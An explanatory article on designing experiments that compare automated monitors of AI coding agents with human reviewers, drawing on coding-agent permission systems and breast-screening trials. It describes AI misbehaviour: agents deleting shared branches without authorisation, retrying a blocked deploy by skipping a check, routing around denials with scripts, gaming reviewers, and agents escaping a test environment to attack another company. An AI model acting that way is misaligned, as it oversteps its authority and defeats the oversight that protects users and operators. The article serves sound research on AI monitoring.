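# Comparing Automated Monitors of AI Outputs with Human Reviewers in Live Use

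## Monitors, human reviewers and live conditions

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes software and also acts on a computer by running commands, changing files, installing packages and sending data over a network. Some of those actions can destroy work or leak secrets, so someone or something has to check them. At first this was usually a human reviewer, a person who judges the agent's outputs or actions. Increasingly it is a monitor, an automated system (usually a classifier or another language model) that judges the same things. Experiments can test which of the two does this better in ordinary work, but they are harder to design than they look.

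Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents, in which a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and tries to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own laptop. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user sees a command like this one and clicks to approve or reject it. In auto mode, a second model decides. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision. It first gives a quick answer of "block" or "allow". If the answer is "block", it reviews the case again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. According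 to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so the second model makes these decisions by default.

OpenAI has made much the same change in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and must ask before it acts outside it. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the same agent, sandbox, and network and file limits under both arrangements. Only the reviewer of the request changes, which is close to ideal for an experiment.

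### The user and the safety reviewer

The person in the branch example is a user in the middle of a task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a person is both trying to get the work done and overseeing the agent that does it. Each permission prompt takes the user away from the task to oversee the agent. After enough prompts, people stop reading them closely, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But the user knows what the request meant better than any other reviewer can.

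People who are careful in one kind of review may not be careful in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The exact percentage is uncertain because these are self-reports from a sample that the researchers did not intend to be representative. Still, the finding is a good reason not to use evidence about code review as evidence about approving commands.

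Dedicated safety reviewers, by contrast, are employees whose job is to read suspicious cases, usually ones a monitor has flagged, and they have no task of their own waiting on the answer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation Apollo Research estimate from company disclosures that less than 0.01% of agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic reaches such a reviewer. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues also found no published test of how reliably these reviewers catch problems.

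When a study compares "AI" with "human review", it matters a great deal which humans took part. In Anthropic's largest comparison, 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts in a test environment, and the monitor stopped far more of the dangerous commands than they did. Because these testers were clicking through prompts, the result leaves open how the monitor would compare with a safety reviewer who had a transcript and half an hour, or even with an attentive user. Anthropic doesn't claim to have settled that question, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

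### Before the action or after it

Review of the branch deletion is synchronous because the command waits until the user or the monitor has responded. Asynchronous review covers outputs or actions that have already taken effect. People do both. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who watched agents as they worked and also went through the results afterwards. Monitors can be synchronous or asynchronous too. Besides Auto-review, OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, checks each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people.

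Synchronous review delays the work, and the reviewer usually has to judge an action before seeing what follows. An asynchronous reviewer can read the whole session, including a series of steps that each look harmless alone, but by then the damage may be done. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident from OpenAI's disclosures in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

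An experiment that compares a synchronous monitor with an asynchronous human reviewer therefore varies both the type of reviewer and the timing of the review. If the monitor prevents more harm, it may be more accurate, or it may only have acted earlier.

### Four rates and one example

If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 0.2%. A monitor that checks every action with a sensitivity (the share of harmful cases it catches) of 90% would catch 18 harmful actions and miss 2. If its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags or blocks) is 1%, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 harmless actions. Its precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) would then be 18 out of about 118, or about 15%.

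Now give the same monitor a test set of 10,000 actions in which half are harmful.

| | 20 harmful actions in 10,000 | 5,000 harmful actions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 18 | 4,500 |
| Harmful, missed | 2 | 500 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | about 100 | 50 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 99% |

The monitor has not changed at all. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both columns, and only the mix of cases differs. In general,

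precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase precision in the first column only from 15% to about 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to about 64%. Overall accuracy is also unhelpful here, because a monitor that allowed everything would be right 99.8% of the time without catching any harm.

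OpenAI has published a snapshot with the same total. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) show 10,000 actions from internal use, which they call illustrative. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. None of the four rates can be calculated from these numbers alone. Calculating them would require knowing how many of the 7 denied actions and how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, and whether anything went wrong among the 9,280 that the monitor did not review.

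Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate (100% minus sensitivity) of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It gives no base rate, but if the rate were 0.2%, as in the example, precision would be about 29%, and most blocked actions would be harmless. The miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so a true rate from about 9% to 30% would fit the data.

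### What a stored test set leaves out

All of these figures could come from an offline evaluation, in which researchers collect and label cases, then run the monitor over the stored set. A live evaluation takes place under live conditions, meaning real work with its actual mix of cases, time pressure and consequences.

The mix of items is the easiest part to correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) considers a deployment of 1,000 items, with 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A natural sample of 100 would contain two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Test builders therefore enrich the sample with rarer items, for instance by using 40 of each kind, and must then weight the results to match the deployment. Each routine item in the enriched sample represents almost 24 deployed ones, while each defect represents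 half of one. A false alarm on a routine item must therefore count nearly 48 times as much as a caught defect when estimating the monitor's precision in deployment.

Weighting the cases cannot reproduce the reviewer's state of mind in live use. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on human oversight use controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks, whereas the developers they consider supervise agents across several projects under time pressure. A person who judges twenty stored cases on a quiet morning is unlikely to perform the same way at the fiftieth prompt of the day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sensible way to measure the difference for cases drawn from past activity. Evaluators first establish the right answer with enough time and resources, then see how much of it overseers catch under the workload of actual deployment.

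Anthropic's experiment also lacked real consequences. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run, and the testers were not working on their own projects. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. People might guard their own database more closely than a stranger's practice files, but they might also click faster when they have a deadline of their own.

In a stored test the case ends with the verdict, but in live use a denial affects what the agent does next. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer way; after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. Of the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot, 4 led the agent to a safer alternative and 3 ended with a question to the user. A false positive may therefore cause no more than one retry, while a correct block may only delay the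 harm if the agent finds another route to it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for agents that try to game the reviewer, and for that reason they halt a run after repeated denials.

Users also react, mostly to being asked for approval too often. Some switch to a mode with no checks, and others write standing permissions that cover nearly everything. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". As a result, an approval system that looks strict on stored cases can end up checking fewer of the dangerous ones in live use.

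Offline tests are still useful. They take few resources, so a developer can reject a bad monitor before using it on real work. They can also cover dangers that rarely appear in live use. Trębacz and colleagues found too few dangerous scenarios in internal traffic, so they measured safety on synthetic sets, where the monitor denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Offline tests are also repeatable. Anthropic could run both versions of its monitor over the same stored cases and measure the effect of the second, slower pass, which cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

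Test sets cannot give one sensitivity that holds everywhere. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same product, used tasks that left it deliberately unclear how far the user's permission reached, and found a far higher miss rate. A summary on a technology site, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that rate as 81.0%, or 115 of 142 overstepping actions. Part of the gap arises because the product allows file edits without running the monitor. Miss rates of 5.7%, 17% and 81% can all be accurate because each measures a different set of cases. Test builders also cannot collect every case in advance because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, an agent is meant to work out its own sequence of steps.

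### What to settle before the first case

A live comparison draws its cases from real work, but the experimenters still have to decide whether to count all 10,000 actions or only the 720 that reach a reviewer, and that choice can bias the result. When a Claude Code user turns on auto mode, the software sets aside that user's broadest standing permissions, so the monitor judges commands that would have run without a prompt in manual mode. Comparing whole sessions therefore measures both how much each arrangement checks and how well it judges.

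Comparisons also have to ask the monitor and the human reviewer to make the same decision. "Is this command dangerous?" and "Did the user authorise it?" are different questions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user can answer the consent question from memory, while a safety reviewer has only the transcript to go on.

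"Human review" is too vague a label, so a comparison should specify with the same precision whether the person was a user in the middle of a task or a dedicated reviewer, what training they had, at what point in the day they judged the output, and how many cases they had already judged.

Finally, the experimenters need to decide what happens after a verdict. It may stop the action, start an investigation, or only be logged, as in shadow running. If verdicts are only logged, the experiment can still measure judgement on real cases, but the agent and the user never have to respond to a rejection.

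## Assigning live cases to the monitor and to people

An organisation that compares a monitor with human reviewers is usually deciding whether the monitor should replace people, filter cases so that people see only the suspicious ones, or check actions that people have already approved. To decide on a replacement, it can compare the monitor's verdicts directly with the reviewers'. To decide on a filter, it has to compare people who read everything with people who read only what the monitor passes on, and the way those people behave matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. To decide on a check after approval, it needs to count the problems the monitor finds that people let through and the false alarms it adds.

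Combining results from trials that test different ways of dividing cases between AI and people produces a figure that applies to none of them. Breast screening has better trials of AI against human readers than any coding product does, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, pools three of them. In one trial AI replaced one of two radiologists, in another it decided how many radiologists should read each image, and in the third it supported a radiologist reading alone. The pooled cancer detection ratio is 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) from 0.83 to 1.55. The review advises against using this pooled result because the trials tested different uses of AI.

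There can also be more than two options. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares automated review and approval of each action with rules that users write for themselves. It counts completed tasks as well as blocked overreach, so an arrangement can't score best by blocking everything.

### Both judge the same cases

In paired shadow running, people keep making the decisions while the software only logs the monitor's verdicts on the same cases. Using the same cases prevents either from looking better as a result of being assigned easier ones.

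The best precedent is ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on it. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 55,581 women as usual, and an AI system also read them, with none of the three seeing the others' verdicts. If any of them marked a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the case still looked suspicious after those tests, a biopsy settled it.

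This went beyond pure shadow running, because a flag from the AI alone could lead to a recall. Otherwise, nobody would have investigated the women whom only the AI had flagged, and the cancers it found in them would have counted as false alarms. Likewise, experimenters who only log a monitor's verdicts must still have someone investigate the cases that the monitor flagged and the human reviewer allowed.

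Of the 269 cancers the trial found, the two radiologists together had flagged 250, the AI 246, and one radiologist plus the AI 261. The pair and the AI had therefore both flagged 227, the pair alone 23 and the AI alone 19. Only those last 42 cases can show whether the AI or the pair was better, and they split almost evenly. The ratio of 246 to 250 is 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. If the same two totals had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 0.83 to 1.17, even with twice as many women in the trial.

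The radiologists in the discussion could see whether a flag came from the AI or from a colleague, and they recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by a colleague. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists were less inclined to recall a woman when they knew two colleagues had found nothing. If so, the trial understates what the AI can do. This explanation fits a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which found that among recalled women, cancer was more common when the AI had raised the flag than when a radiologist had. Whoever settles a dispute between a monitor and a human reviewer should therefore not know which of them objected.

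With coding agents, a monitor can easily shadow users by judging the same commands as they answer permission prompts, without showing them its verdicts. Having users shadow the monitor is much harder, because asking them for verdicts once the monitor makes the decisions brings back the interruptions it was meant to remove, and they soon learn that their answers have no effect. A safety reviewer who reads transcripts afterwards can shadow a monitor more naturally.

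Pairing also covers only the actions that reach both reviewers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Those commands have no human verdict to pair with the monitor's.

The larger weakness of shadow running is that the monitor's verdicts are recorded but don't affect the session. An agent's next action can depend on whether its last one succeeded. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Suppose the monitor would have blocked an agent's twelfth action, but the user approved it. Every later action then follows from that approval. Analysts can compare the two reviewers fairly up to and including their first disagreement. After that, they can still see how the monitor judges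 single actions, but not how the session would have gone under its control. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial, so the problem affects a sizeable minority of sessions.

People also adapt when they can see the monitor's output, and shadow running hides this effect because it keeps the output from them. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists made their first reading without any AI information, and one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In the MASAI trial, also in Sweden, radiologists could see the AI's risk scores as they read, and detection rose by 29%. The trials used different software, which may explain part of the gap. But the MASAI organisers showed the scores so that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer women with low-risk ones.

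### Separate groups, drawn at random

To capture such changes in behaviour, experimenters have to run each arrangement in live use and randomly assign different cases to each. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. After each X-ray, the hospital's image system randomly assigned the examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each image. In the AI group, software scored each image from 1 to 10; two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, because they rolled a die before each reading session to decide which group's images to read.

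Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, and the AI arm required 44% fewer readings with almost the same number of false positives (772 against 765). Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. MASAI's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings after a screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, or about 82 women against 93. The AI arm thus had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer discovered in the next two years.

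A monitor may also block more actions than people do without preventing more harm. Some of the blocked actions would have done no damage, and the agent may have carried out others by a different route. A randomised comparison should therefore count the harm that still occurs in each arm.

MASAI's results also changed as the trial went on. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.1 in the control arm among the first 80,033 participants. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves roughly 94 cancers in the AI arm and 58 in the control arm among the last 26,000 women, so the ratio rose from 1.2 to about 1.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, though chance could also explain an increase of this size. If they are right, a one-month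 trial measures how people perform while they are still new to the monitor.

MASAI could assign single examinations because a decision about one woman cannot change another woman's mammogram. But a decision about one of a coding agent's actions can change what the agent does next. For example, when the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, its first attempt might have been randomly assigned to the monitor and blocked. The agent might then have wrapped the same deletion in a script, which was randomly assigned to the user, who approved it, and the branches were deleted. This would count as one catch for the monitor and one miss for the user, although the user might have refused the first, plainer request.

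Assigning whole sessions keeps the retry in the same arm as the denial, so the experiment includes the agent's reaction. But the same user then moves between arms. Someone who has spent the morning in auto mode may read the afternoon's prompts more attentively, and a standing rule written in one manual session still applies in the next. Experimenters who want to know how months of prompts affect a person's attention have to assign users instead of sessions and keep each user in one arm throughout.

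Even assigning cases by user does not always keep the two groups separate. Colleagues copy each other's settings, and one person's agent can delete another's work, so it may be necessary to assign whole teams or companies. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees at once, so in such an experiment they would count as one unit.

Whatever the unit, some users will leave the arm they were given. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a keypress changes the mode mid-session, and the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Dropping these users, or counting them under the mode they ended up in, would undo the randomisation, because people switch for reasons connected with risk. MASAI's analysts kept every woman in her assigned arm, including 342 in the AI arm whose images the software failed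 to analyse.

Switching between modes dilutes the measured effect. If 20% of those assigned to manual mode switch to auto and 10% of those assigned to auto mode switch to manual, the measured difference will be about 70% of the full effect, assuming that the switchers resemble everyone else. Some sessions cannot use auto mode at all, for example because they run on an older model. Experimenters should exclude these sessions before random assignment.

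Pairing and randomisation also work well together. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* draws on a British trial of an older kind of computer-aided mammography. The trial randomly assigned women to double reading, to a single reader with computer aid, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. An organisation could likewise use shadow running for most sessions, to measure judgement precisely, and assign a small share outright to the monitor or to people, to see what happens when the verdicts take effect.

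Screening also differs from agent oversight in ways that design cannot change. Cancer registries and biopsies eventually revealed most of the cancers that MASAI's readers had missed, but a leaked password may never be discovered. Eleven of MASAI's sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year and had no task of their own on hold while they read each image. Radiologists also read every image and made the final decision on recall, and they recalled only 38.9% of even the images that the AI rated most suspicious. In auto mode, a person may never see an action that the monitor allows.

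### How many cases are enough

Fifty actions from one session tell an experimenter less than fifty actions from fifty sessions. They share a user, a task and an agent, and a single misread instruction can produce a whole string of harmful commands. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample they would otherwise need by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of actions in each session and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a session are. It is 0 if two actions from the same session are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all outcomes in a session are the same. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. An experiment with 100,000 actions then carries about as much information as 29,000 independent ones, and analysts who ignore this will report confidence intervals little more than half as wide as they should be.

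Larger units inflate the variance more. If the experimenters assign users who each run 20 sessions of 50 actions, m is 1,000, and even a ρ of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11. The formula also implies that a session, however long, gives no more information than 1/ρ independent actions, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. Recruiting more users is therefore better than watching the same ones for longer.

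Harmful actions are also rare. At a base rate of 0.2%, experimenters need 100,000 actions to collect 200 harmful ones. In a paired design, the monitor and the human reviewer both judge all 200. A randomised design needs about 200 harmful actions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% sensitivity. It therefore requires 200,000 actions in total, provided that someone can find every harmful action among them.

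The size of the clustering factor depends on the outcome being compared. If the experimenters compare the share of all actions that end in harm, m is all 50 actions in a session, and they need 3.45 times as many actions. If they compare sensitivity, which they calculate from harmful actions alone, m is the number of harmful actions per session. That number is often one, in which case they need no correction.

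Many organisations would accept a monitor that does about as well as people and saves time. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, and they adopt the monitor only if the whole confidence interval stays within it. ScreenTrustCAD used a margin of a 15% relative loss in detected cancers because earlier work had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists, so women already ran that risk depending on who read their images. The AI alone passed because the lower end of its interval was 0.93, above the limit of 0.85. If the AI and the radiologists had been tested on separate groups of the same size, the interval would have reached down to about 0.83 and the AI would have failed.

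MASAI allowed a relative increase of up to 20% in interval cancers, and its planners calculated that testing this limit required 100,000 women. Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, the upper end of which is just inside the limit of 1.20. The confidence interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with a modest rise in interval cancers as well as a fall. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless states that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the same 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

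A trial can also miss its non-inferiority end point without showing that the AI was worse. *PROTEUS*, a randomised trial of AI support for reading ultrasound scans of the heart under stress, missed its end point even though its best estimate favoured the AI by 0.09. The interval ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the trial could not rule out a loss much larger than the allowed 0.05. The result was too imprecise to show whether the AI was better or worse.

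Tests of monitors are at serious risk of this kind of imprecision. Suppose that the monitor and the human reviewers each catch 90% of harmful actions, and the organisation will accept a monitor that catches up to five percentage points fewer than the reviewers. A randomised trial would then need about 565 harmful cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the monitor is within that margin. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, each arm would need more than 280,000 actions.

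The margin is also of little use if the comparator is poor. If users approve nearly every prompt, a monitor can be non-inferior to them and still miss most of the danger. A worse monitor may fall within the margin if many users switch modes during the trial, because switching makes the two arms more alike. Experimenters should therefore also report results for the users who stayed in their assigned mode, even though that comparison is no longer randomized.

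### Switching everyone, or moving them in stages

Some organisations cannot have the monitor decide some cases and people decide others at the same time, perhaps because all their teams work on the same servers. They can instead switch everyone together, with the monitor deciding in some weeks and people in others, in random order. This measures the effect on the whole organisation, including how one user's session affects another's.

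Switching to the monitor once and comparing results before and after is not enough to isolate its effect. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared results from a Spanish breast screening programme before and after it introduced AI. For mammograms alone, as Hernström and colleagues summarise it, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Elías-Cabot and colleagues matched the two groups of women on recorded characteristics, but matching cannot remove the effects of other changes between the two periods.

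Such changes happen quickly with coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. The share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Either trend could make people look more and more careless in a before-and-after comparison, whatever the monitor did. New versions of the monitor make the comparison even harder to interpret.

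Repeated random switching deals with trends only if there are enough periods. With weekly switching and two weeks of each arrangement, there are six possible orders, so even the most lopsided result would occur by chance one time in six. Six weeks of each allow 924 orders. Shorter periods would allow more orders in the same time, but they also leave more room for carry-over, because some sessions will straddle a switch and users' habits won't change immediately. Experimenters can discard the first day or two of each period, though this only helps with effects that fade that quickly.

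A staged rollout suits an organisation that has already decided to introduce the monitor but can't move everyone at once. The organisation divides users or teams into groups, switches the groups in random order, and compares those that have switched with those still waiting. Both are observed over the same weeks, so a general trend affects both. The comparison gets weaker as fewer users or teams are left waiting, and it ends when the last group switches, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. Analysts have to compare groups within the same week, because most of the "after" weeks come late in the rollout, and pooling all the "before" weeks and all the "after" weeks would mix the time trend with the monitor's effect.

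Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages but did not assign customers to the stages at random. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* describes the March 2026 launch as a preview for customers on the Team plan, using two recent models. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team customers in August, and large companies on the Enterprise plan were to follow. Comparing early and late groups would therefore mean comparing individuals and small teams with large companies.

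### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Before that default, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic used their sessions to compare the two modes. Unlike the test with 1,053 paid testers, this comparison drew on real work. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database (one that a running service depends on).

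At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level tested, and Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. The figures come without the number of sessions or a confidence interval. Even if the gap is far too large to be chance, several things other than a better reviewer could explain it.

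People choose a mode to fit the work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro switches back to approving actions himself when Claude Code reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, and he checks each review before it goes out. If other users do the same with risky tasks, manual sessions will be riskier to begin with. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so the person watching may account for some of the harm avoided in auto mode.

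The manual group may also have included weaker agents that made more mistakes, because manual mode runs on older models and auto mode does not. On the other hand, users leave auto mode running for hours or overnight, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Restricting the sample to opted-in accounts is a smaller problem, since it applies to both modes. It mainly limits how widely the result generalizes, because companies with the most sensitive code are probably among the least likely to share their data.

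Grading by a model is more troubling because the grader may make the same mistakes as the language model that decided what to block. Anthropic had found that its monitor's typical mistake was to treat the user as having consented when they had not. If the grader makes that mistake about the same session, it will score the harm as something the user asked for, and the case will be left out of the auto mode count. In manual sessions, the user has clicked "approve" on a harmful command but may never have asked for it, and how the grader treats that click could change the 6.3% a good deal. Anthropic could test the grader by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing the mode, but its post does not report such a check.

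The most basic difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If, hypothetically, its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, converting the percentages to shares of all sessions would reverse the ranking.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
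| Flagged sessions (hypothetical rates) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

The ranking reverses if the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3 ÷ 2.4) as often as manual ones. Longer sessions could have that effect because they give the systems more to flag. The systems could equally have flagged manual sessions more often, which would make auto mode's real advantage larger than the published one. Neither column includes harm in unflagged sessions.

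Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* mentions that the sessions were flagged, but it presents the two shares as a likelihood of unrequested harm that is more than twice as high under manual approval. The data support that claim only for flagged sessions, and a reader could easily take it to cover all sessions. Anthropic could largely settle whether it holds for all of them by publishing the flagging rate for each mode and grading a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

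### A random order for 14 August

Anthropic could have run the experiment properly when it changed the default on 14 August 2026. It could have randomly divided all eligible accounts that had not chosen a default into four groups, keeping each Team customer's accounts in the same group. The first group would have received the new default on 14 August, and the others on 28 August, 11 September and 25 September. For six weeks, some accounts would have had the old default and others the new one, all using the same models.

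Anthropic appears to have the technical means to assign live cases to the monitor or to people. Its documentation mentions feature flags, which are remote switches that turn functions on for only some sessions, and describes a gradual rollout of another part of auto mode.

Analysts would then draw sessions at random from every group, whether or not the sessions had been flagged, and have them graded by people who didn't know the mode. They would count each account under the default it had received, even if the user switched back. This would measure the effect of changing the default, which is the change Anthropic was considering. Accounts that had not opted in to data use would still be missing, but the comparison would be fair among the rest.

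If serious unrequested harm occurs in 0.06% of sessions under the old default and the new one halves that rate, the analysts would need about 78,000 sessions under each default for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to account for users who contribute many sessions. People could not read that many transcripts, so a model would have to do most of the grading, with people checking a sample of its grades.

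A random order would have delayed the change to auto mode for some users by up to six weeks, but Anthropic was already making Enterprise customers wait about a month so that their administrators could review it. Users in the later groups could also have turned auto mode on themselves at any time. These facts weaken an objection Anthropic might raise, that it already believed auto mode to be safer and the delay would have left some users with worse protection.

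## Finding out which outputs were harmful

Sensitivity and the false positive rate both compare a reviewer's verdicts with the truth, so experimenters first have to find out which outputs were harmful. If they use the human reviewer's verdicts as the truth, since they already have them, every disagreement counts as an error by the monitor, and the results can't show that a monitor judges better than people. Using the monitor's verdicts instead makes it impossible to show that people judge better.

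Monitors and human reviewers also both make too many mistakes for either's judgments to be treated as the correct answers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for judging AI agents that answer businesses' customers. Monitors and human reviewers each decided whether an agent had completed the customer's task, and the paper scores both against audited labels. For one agent, the monitor judged 75.6% of conversations correctly and the human reviewers 67.9%. For another, both judged 75.0% correctly, although the monitor recognised 68.6% of the completed tasks and the human reviewers only 51.4%. These figures come without confidence intervals, so the ranking is uncertain.

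Using another AI system to judge which outputs were harmful doesn't settle the question either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigation relied partly on AI analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt, an outside investigator, found that this analysis was often wrong or hard to understand and left out key details.

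Experimenters need reference labels, separate verdicts that they treat as the truth when scoring the monitor and the human reviewer. The people who produce these labels should have more time and information than the monitor or the reviewer had.

### A written standard of harm

Labellers need a written standard before they see the first case. In the branch deletion described earlier, one labeller might call it harmless because the server had a backup, while another might call it harmful because the user never asked for it. The standard can prevent this disagreement by having labellers record separately whether the action could destroy or leak something, whether the user had authorised it, and whether damage followed. The experimenters then combine the answers by a fixed rule.

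Luo and Gao's system uses separate monitors for narrow questions, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. A set of rules then combines their answers into one of seven outcomes for the whole conversation. If the definition of failure changes, the developers edit only the rules. Luo and Gao classify whole conversations because some failures, such as asking a customer twice for the same information, don't show in any single message.

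The standard should also state which evidence labellers may use. For example, whether an agent was right to promise delivery in three days depends on the business's policy. Luo and Gao keep all such facts in one store with recorded versions, so that all monitors judge a conversation against the same facts. For a coding agent, the equivalent evidence is the user's messages, the project's rules and the permissions in force at the time of the decision.

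Some cases will remain unclear, for instance because nothing in the transcript shows who owned the branches. Forcing labellers to answer yes or no hides this, so it is better to let them answer "cannot tell" and to calculate the results twice, counting the unclear cases first as harmful and then as harmless. If the monitor does better than the human reviewer under one count and worse under the other, the experiment hasn't shown which is better.

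### Blind labels and disputes

Two labellers should judge each case without seeing the monitor's verdict, the human reviewer's verdict or each other's. The agent's response to a denial reveals the verdict, so someone has to cut the transcript off at the point of decision before the labellers read it.

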